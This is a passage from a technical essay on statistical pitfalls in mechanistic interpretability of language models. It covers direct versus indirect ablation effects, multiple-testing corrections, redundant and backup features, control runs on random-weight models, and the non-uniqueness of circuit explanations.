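*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, explains how to measure total and direct effects. To find the total effect, the researcher changes A and lets the rest of the model respond. To find the direct effect, the researcher changes only the value of A that C receives, which in this chain is the same as ablating A while holding B at its original value. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses path patching, a version of the second method,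 to decide which edges to draw between components already selected.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both driven by C | yes | no | no |
| A and C in the chain A → B → C | yes | yes | no |
| A and B in the chain A → B → C | yes | yes | yes |

A chain of ten features has nine direct links, but 45 pairs have a total effect. An ablation screen with enough prompts would report all 45 pairs, and none would be a statistical error. A reader who took them all for direct links would infer 36 that don't exist. Ablation can also miss a direct link. If B = 0.8A and C = 0.5B − 0.4A, the direct and indirect effects of A on C cancel, and ordinary ablation finds no link from A to C.

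Whether a link is direct also depends on which features the network includes. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on Geneformer's residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer passes to the next. Any effect of layer 5 on layer 17 must pass through the residual stream of the layers between. Of the 1,393,850 links in the exhaustive screen, 699,204 run from layer 5 to layer 11 or 17. None of these could be direct in a network that included the features of every layer and the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Kendiukhov's most connected "hub" has 2,138 links, but this number includes indirect influence as well as direct connections.

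A researcher who only wants direct links between residual-stream features can limit the family of tests to adjacent layers. In a 28-layer model with 32,768 features per layer, that reduces the number of candidate links from 406 billion to 29 billion and the required z-score from 7.41 to 7.06. An ordinary ablation run then measures the direct effects, because no other layer lies between the two layers tested.

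Many published feature networks estimate direct links from gradients instead, because exact ablation takes too much computation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps the features with the largest estimated effects on the output, then filters the edges between them in a similar way. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) follows this approach and acknowledges that it does not fully ablate the edges. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls exact ablation intractable even for single features in Pythia-70M, whose SAEs have nearly 600,000 features. An edge estimated from gradients may be direct in principle, but the estimate is subject to the errors of a linear approximation.

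### What indirect links do to a whole network

Novelli and Lizier (2020), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, measured the damage on simulated networks whose true links they knew. The networks had 71 to 200 nodes and included regular rings, random networks, networks with hubs, networks with separate modules, and two maps of connections in the macaque brain. They simulated activity on each network and tried to recover its links with three methods:

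- **Pairwise mutual information** tests whether two nodes are related. In most of these simulations, it is equivalent to correlation.
- **Pairwise transfer entropy** tests whether one node's past helps to predict another node's present, beyond what the second node's own past already shows.
- **Multivariate transfer entropy**, the per-target method of Novelli and colleagues, also takes into account the sources already selected for the target.

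Both pairwise methods used a Bonferroni correction that limited the chance of a false source to 1% for each target, so chance alone should produce at most two false links on average in a network of 200 nodes. But in the networks with hubs, fewer than 40% of the links from pairwise mutual information were real, even with 10,000 time samples. Multivariate transfer entropy was almost perfectly accurate on the same data.

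More data lowered the precision of pairwise transfer entropy. Common causes and chains create weak dependencies between nodes that have no direct link, and a longer recording makes these dependencies detectable. The transfer entropy between such nodes is non-zero, so the null hypothesis is false for them. Novelli and Lizier also blame the Bonferroni correction because the tests are not independent, but that cannot be the explanation, since the correction is valid under any dependence.

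The extra links changed the overall picture of each network:

- They created shortcuts, so the average distance between nodes looked too short.
- They closed triangles, so nodes looked too clustered. Correlation makes this unavoidable when links are strong: if A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28.
- They gave ordinary nodes up to ten times their true number of incoming links or more, and offered routes around the real hubs. With pairwise transfer entropy, some hubs were no more central than nodes at the edge of the network.
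- In one macaque network, they linked the two hemispheres so densely that the division between them was hard to see.

Lowering α removes some of these links, but also many real ones. In the more realistic of the two macaque simulations, multivariate transfer entropy found far more real links than the pairwise methods at the same false-positive rate. It was less precise there than in the simpler simulations, possibly because the recordings were too coarse and the method assumed linear relationships. With short recordings, the pairwise methods sometimes found more real links.

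The warning about pairwise links should also apply to features, which have common causes and chains too. The multivariate method is harder to apply to them. It used up to 10,000 samples for 100 or 200 nodes in the simpler simulations, and it is guaranteed to find the right network only if no relevant node is missing. An SAE layer has tens of thousands of features and still leaves part of the activations unexplained.

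### Why associations do not identify effects

Guo and colleagues studied how well associations predict a feature's effect on the output, using GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They scored features from recorded activations and outputs alone, and kept those that passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests at 5%.

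Activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts provably do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. They show how the output responds to combinations of activations that occur naturally, but an intervention can create a combination that never does. Any function that fits the records can be changed by adding a term that is zero on the recorded activations and varies only in a direction along which they never vary. The new function fits every record equally well, so every correlation, test and regression gives the same result. But the two functions can predict effects of any size, and of opposite sign, for an intervention in that direction.

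In experiments by Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9% of a typical steering change (adding a multiple of a feature's direction) lay outside the range of recorded variation. The figure is so high partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, and 11 prompts can vary in no more than ten directions.

If two activations are always equal, collecting more prompts would not show which one affects the output. Suppose the output depends only on the second, with a slope of 1. Regressing the output on the first also gives a slope of 1, but changing the first alone has no effect.

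For a linear regression, or probe, Guo and colleagues divide the gap between the predicted change and the first-order effect of the intervention into three parts:

- The output may respond along a curve, so the average slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt.
- The regression gives the feature credit for everything that varies with it, while the intervention changes only the feature.
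- The size of an ablation varies between prompts, and the output may be unusually sensitive on the prompts where the feature is most active.

They then ablated single features and compared the results with the probe's predictions and with gradient estimates for each prompt. The table shows how often the predictions and the gradient estimates each had the right sign when the ablation had any effect.

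| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than chance largely because it often predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. The probe reads the feature only at the last token of the prompt, where many features are inactive. Probes that average over the whole prompt mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average.

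Associations were also a poor guide to which feature matters most. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues looked for the selected feature with the largest response to a small steering change. The gradient ranked that feature first in all 28, while the association score did so in only four, compared with about three expected by chance. The gradient's advantage is limited to moderate changes. When they steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most of the selected features.

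### Redundant features and missed links

Suppose features A₁ and A₂ are always active together, each with a value of 1, and B = min(1, A₁ + A₂). Ablating both lowers B to 0, but ablating either one alone leaves it at 1. Because each single ablation has exactly zero effect, a screen that ablates one feature at a time will miss both links no matter how many prompts it uses.

If B had no ceiling and were instead the average of A₁ and A₂, ablating either feature would halve B, and a test could detect both links. Methods that test what a feature adds once the others are known, such as knockoffs and multivariate transfer entropy, can miss near-duplicates with or without the ceiling.

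Features look more redundant in some SAEs than in others. When Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features from LlamaScope SAEs, 96% to 98% of the tokens had their rank at most double among the model's predictions, as read from the same layer. For most GemmaScope SAEs, the share was 62% to 71%. The two families mostly belong to different models, so the difference may not be entirely due to the SAEs.

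Kendiukhov measured redundancy by ablating related features together. The standardised effect of ablating two features was on average 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 0.59 times the sum. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, but standardisation alone may explain these ratios. If the standardised effect is the mean change divided by its standard deviation across cells, two equal, independent effects with no redundancy would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, and three would give 1/√3, or 0.58. This is because adding independent effects raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. Ratios based on the unstandardised changes would show whether the features are redundant.

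The evidence for backups is stronger in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from three attention heads that help write the correct name. In the intact model, the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

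*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes that such components are dormant until something fails. It varies the strength of the main component's signal gradually instead of only deleting it. In four language models, 68 of 81 later directions changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of them opposed it. A backup that switched on only after a failure would show no change at first and then a sudden rise. On the sentences with names, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

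A component that always opposes another usually has some effect in the intact model, so a screen can detect it with more prompts, but a truly dormant backup has no effect there to detect. Under the straight-line account, a screen can still miss some links, because a component's opposition can cancel its other contributions at the normal signal strength.

### Ablating features together

One remedy is to ablate a whole group. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed nine features selected for one task, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 random choices. This comparison controls for the possibility that removing any nine active features would cause the model to fail. With only 20 random sets, though, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which would not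 remain significant after correcting for even two groups. A group test also does not show which features in the group matter.

Gong and colleagues' remedy is to ablate each component twice, once in the intact model and once with a known set of other components removed, and rank the components by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. This fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right set. It also produces a ranking rather than a test. Averaged over the eight backups, only 56% of the heads ranked at or above each one were backups.

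The table shows how each approach would change the family in the running example, with 1,000 source features, 1,000 targets and a 5% FWER.

| What the researcher ablates | Ablation runs per prompt | Tests | Required z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed groups of ten features | 100 | 100,000 | 5.03 |
| Each feature alone | 1,000 | 1 million | 5.45 |
| Each feature alone, then again with one known set removed | about 2,000 | about 2 million | 5.57 |
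| Every group in a fixed binary tree | 1,999 | about 2 million | 5.57 |
| Every pair | 499,500 | 499.5 million | 6.47 |
| Every set of three | 166 million | 166 billion | 7.29 |

The binary tree starts with all 1,000 features and divides each group in two until only single features remain. It covers groups of many sizes but only doubles the number of tests. It works best if near-duplicates are identified before the test and placed in the same small branch. Backups that do not resemble the main feature may share only a very large group with it, and ablating hundreds of features at once may disrupt the model too much for the result to be informative.

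Testing every pair or every set of three is limited by computation more than by the stricter threshold. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 6,620 prompts for sets of three, compared with 3,960 for single features, but each prompt needs 166,000 times as many ablation runs. The results are also harder to interpret. If A₁ alone affects B, nearly all of the 999 pairs that contain A₁ will affect B too. To find redundancy, the researcher has to test whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

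d₁₂ − d₁ − d₂,

where d₁₂ is the change in B when both features are ablated, and d₁ and d₂ are the changes when each is ablated alone.

Removing one known set is much more practical than searching 50 sets for the one that reveals the most backups, which would require about 50 million tests and a z-score of at least 6.11.

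## Control runs on networks known to lack the mechanism

A researcher can check an entire screening procedure by running it on a network known to lack the mechanism, where it should find no links. If it still reports links, the threshold, the p-values or the researcher's interpretation of a link may be wrong. The check also covers steps that a Bonferroni-type correction assumes are sound, such as choosing the prompts and calculating the p-values.

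### The dead salmon

The best-known control run comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

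Bennett and colleagues reported a voxel if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity passed, as did a smaller one in the spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would have p-values below 0.001 by chance. When they controlled the FWER or the FDR, no voxel passed, even at a level of 25%. For the FWER they used a method that accounts for the image's smoothness, because they considered the Bonferroni correction too strict for neighbouring voxels.

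Many researchers skipped the correction at the time. Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, and 74% of them had used a correction. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections in brain imaging.

Chance alone could explain the active voxels in the dead salmon, so correcting for multiple comparisons removed them. The same correction could not remove the false links in Achard and colleagues' dead rats, because those links came from real correlations in the data. A control run exposes both kinds of false positive.

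### What each control removes

Controls are easier to design for a neural network than for a fish, because a researcher can remove one property of the network and keep the rest. The table lists five options.

| Control | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout the model | The architecture and the prompts | The result is no stronger than in an untrained model |
| Random weights in the layers only | The above and the trained token embeddings | The trained layers add nothing to the embeddings |
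| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of each label | The activations are unrelated to the labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The chosen directions matter no more than random ones |
| Control prompts | The model and its weights | The effect is no larger than on prompts that lack the behaviour |

Ablating feature A in an untrained model can change feature B, because the random weights still carry signals forward. An untrained model therefore does not satisfy the null hypothesis of an ordinary ablation test, and reporting such a link is not a statistical error. This control shows how strong links can be without training, which can help a researcher choose a minimum effect size.

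Ablation effects have no labels to shuffle, so the closest equivalent is to flip their signs, as in the max-statistic method, which tests for a mean of zero. In a screen based on correlation, the researcher can shuffle the prompts, pairing feature A's value on one prompt with feature B's value on another.

Rotation is a useful control only if the score depends on the directions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested linear maps that translate one language model's activations into another's. Linear CKA, a common similarity measure, compares the two sets of activations without using the map. A random rotation therefore left CKA at 0.61, although the map's predictions became worse than guessing the average.

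The study also changed an activation in one model, used the map to transfer the change to the other model, and compared the effects on the two outputs. The correlation between the effects was 0.80 for the real map and about zero for the rotated one. A rule that accepted maps with either high similarity or accurate predictions passed 12 of 20 control maps, while the intervention test rejected all 20.

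### An untrained language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper that has since been revised, describes a similar experiment on BERT (an early language model) with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the experimenters averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied, and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

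The experimenters deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that a correction would remove the correlations. This is plausible with 300 sentences but might not hold for a larger sample, because some of the correlations may be real. Even an untrained model gives different words different activations, and some words are more common in positive reviews. In a family of 10,000 tests, a true correlation of 0.1 has about a 0.2% chance of passing the Bonferroni correction with 300 sentences, but an even chance with about 2,100.

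In the harder cases, a result is far above chance but no better than an untrained model would give. The paper's appendix proposes a direct test for this, in which the researcher draws many sets of random weights and applies the same method to each resulting model. The p-value is the share of all the models, including the trained one, that score at least as high as the trained one. The table gives results for three kinds of probe, each with 100 control models.

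| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Control models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | All weights random | No layer differed significantly from the controls |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers beat the controls |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Random layers, trained embeddings | The final layers beat the controls |

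Every trained BERT layer predicted sentiment much better than random guessing, so comparing the layers only with chance would have suggested a strong finding. In the places experiment, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. The paper warns against concluding that the other BERT layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words and survives random layers, so the test measures only what training adds.

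With 100 control models, the p-value cannot be below 1/101, or 0.0099. No layer could therefore pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0042 and therefore at least 239 control models.

Random weights can also produce interpretable features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and found that, in many settings, the SAEs for untrained models scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those for trained ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the interpretable features of untrained models tend to be simple, such as features that respond to a single token. Links between clearly labelled features are therefore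 weak evidence that training built a mechanism.

### A threshold from the strongest control link

The max-statistic approach also works with control models, and it needs only one number from each:

1. Create 99 control models with different random weights.
2. Run the full screen on each, including SAE training if the real screen used SAEs.
3. Record the strength of the strongest link in each control network.
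4. Sort the 99 values and take the fifth largest as the threshold.
5. Report the links in the trained model that are stronger than this.

If the trained model's network were another draw from the same distribution as the control networks, its strongest link would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. Nineteen control models are enough for this guarantee if a link must be stronger than every link in all 19. But the threshold is then less stable, so the actual risk for a particular set of 19 typically differs from 5% by about five percentage points, compared with about two for a set of 99.

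Comparison with control models generally gives only weak control of the FWER, since those models contain none of the learned links. Strong control requires that links not created by training be no stronger in the trained model than in the control models. This condition could easily fail if training makes all activations larger, so the researcher should measure strength relative to each feature's usual activation or variability. The method also takes much more computation than flipping signs. In the running example, 99 control models would require 9.9 million ablation runs, as well as training new SAEs.

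A simpler option is to pool all the control links and use their 99th percentile as the threshold. One percent of the control links exceed it by construction, so about 10,000 false links would pass in a network with a million such links. For normally distributed statistics, this threshold corresponds to an absolute z-score of only 2.58.

### The control floor in Circuit-Diff

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use such a percentile to find features related to a fact. They edit the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change one fact, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They compare the features that contribute to the answer before and after the edit. Each node in their graphs is one feature at one token. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the later graph had been inactive before the edit, so having been inactive is, on its own, weak evidence that a feature matters.

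To shorten the list, Friedman and Song use control prompts about facts that the edit should not change, such as the locations of other landmarks in Paris. They pool the absolute changes in node activation on these prompts and set the floor at the 99th percentile. They then keep a node on the edited prompt only if its activation changes by more than the floor. This keeps 14.0% of the nodes that gained activation and 3.2% of those that lost it.

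If the nodes on the edited prompt behaved like those on the control prompts, about 1% would pass by chance. That would be ten in a graph of 1,000 nodes, and at least one would almost certainly pass if the nodes were independent. The Bonferroni correction would limit this risk to 5% by setting the floor at the 99.995th percentile, which would take at least 20,000 control nodes to estimate. Friedman and Song do not report the number of nodes in their graphs, so the number expected to pass by chance is unknown.

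The floor is more useful for estimating the share of false results. If about 1% of nodes pass by chance and 14.0% pass in total, roughly one in 14 of the nodes that gained activation is a chance result. (Friedman and Song also use 14.0% as a "chance level" in one comparison, but there it means the share of passing nodes in a random selection, not the false-positive rate.)

However, the 1% holds only if the edit disturbs irrelevant nodes equally on both kinds of prompt, which is doubtful. The tool that extracts the features was trained on the unedited model. It fits the edited model much worse on the edited prompts, but about as well as before on the control prompts. Some nodes may therefore pass because of the poor fit.

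One highly ranked feature appeared in 12 of 25 edits, and Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects editing itself. Control prompts may not reveal such features, but a control edit to an unrelated fact could.

Interventions on the selected nodes had mixed results. When Friedman and Song amplified the top 5% of nodes that gained activation and passed the floor, the logit for the new answer rose by 8.16, compared with 4.94 when they amplified the same number of nodes chosen by influence on the answer. Choosing nodes by influence worked better for suppressing the old answer.

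### Random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) earlier compared published circuits with random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Two of the published circuits were built into artificial models, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. The discovered circuits reproduced the model's behaviour much better than random circuits of similar size. For two tasks in GPT-2 Small, they even did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

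Shi and colleagues also tested whether each edge was necessary. To find out how much removing an unnecessary edge affects performance, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. They counted an original edge as necessary if removing it had a larger effect than more than 90% of these random removals.

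They applied the Bonferroni correction across the circuit's edges, but their null hypothesis was that an edge is necessary, the opposite of the null hypothesis in a search for links. The correction therefore limits the risk of wrongly calling any edge unnecessary, not the number of irrelevant edges that remain. An irrelevant edge that behaves like the added ones has a 10% chance of counting as necessary even with unlimited data.

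The test found unnecessary edges in both GPT-2 Small circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from one and 50% from the other with little loss. A circuit from a small model passed the test, but they could still remove some of its edges without harm. The added edges in that model had almost no effect, so even a very weak edge could look necessary by comparison.

Comparisons with random circuits can also mislead if the circuits differ in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two reasonable analyses of the same behaviour attributed it to different parts of a model. With all sizes pooled, discovered circuits disagreed in 73% of pairs and random ones in 68%, so the discovered circuits appeared less stable. But random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touched all 156 components of the model, so they all led to the same claim. When the study held size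 fixed, discovered circuits disagreed in 27% of pairs and random ones in 42%.

### Rejecting every control feature

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also trains SAEs on two layers in each of two Pythia models. It labels each feature with the next token that is most overrepresented when the feature fires, and accepts the label if that token is more than four times as common as usual.

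The rule rejected all 16 control features. Each of the four SAEs had four controls: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a real feature with added noise, and a feature that almost never fired. This was an easy test, since no control had a ratio above 1.2. Even the features with added noise had lost nearly all of their association, which was 137 to 187 before the noise.

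The experimenters then took the 150 features with the highest ratios from each SAE and ablated them on separate text. They counted a label as supported if ablation worsened predictions of the labelled token significantly more than other predictions. For comparison with each feature, they ablated three others with similar activity but different labels. Of the 600 selected features, 191 had labels too rare in that text to test, and four had no suitable match.

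Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405 labels, compared with 0.5% for the matched controls. The control figure is low partly because a control counted as a pass only if most of its three matched features passed. With one matched feature each, 2% passed, close to the 2.5% expected by chance at the cut-off of 1.96. If 2% of the 405 labels passed by chance, about eight of the 183 supported labels would be false.

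The other 55% may still be correct, because the ablation test can miss real effects. To check this, the experimenters ablated directions that should strongly affect the labelled token. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller model, but in the larger one the ablation often had the opposite effect to the one intended. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 30% of labels had no support from either intervention.

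The experimenters fixed their main analysis in advance but changed several parts after seeing the first results. The original analysis gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls, so the main finding does not depend on the changes.

### Several explanations can fit

Control runs show whether a method also finds explanations where there is nothing to explain, but not whether the explanation it finds in a trained model is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this non-uniqueness as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a small example.

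Suppose a model copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two features A and B, and outputs 1 if either feature is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit does not identify a unique one, because A alone and B alone are equally small and swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 but the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules out that circuit. The same experiment with B rules out the circuit with only A. This suggests a remedy for screens that miss redundant features, because switching on either feature while both are off reveals its link to the output.

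Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in trained models small enough to search exhaustively. One model had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Several circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the model's internal states under every intervention tested, and each did so at more than one place in the network.

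*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers five objections to its argument:

- Better methods may solve these problems without statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical.
- A model may implement one true algorithm. Even so, researchers need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.
- Researchers can prefer the simplest explanation. This often helps, but it cannot choose between A and B in the example.
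- Explanations could simply describe a model's behaviour, without causal claims. That works for observations, but many interpretability claims are about what a component does.
- Usefulness may matter more than truth. A test of usefulness also needs a control, because an empty explanation might score well too.

The second objection partly holds in the example, where the ambiguity came from using too few interventions and one more identifies the full mechanism. The paper accepts this but points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions would be enough in a large model.

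Screening individual links avoids part of the problem, because there is only one correct answer to whether ablating A changes B by more than a stated minimum, on average over a stated population of prompts. The ambiguity returns when a researcher presents the resulting network as the mechanism behind a behaviour, because a network with no false links may still be one of several that reproduce that behaviour.
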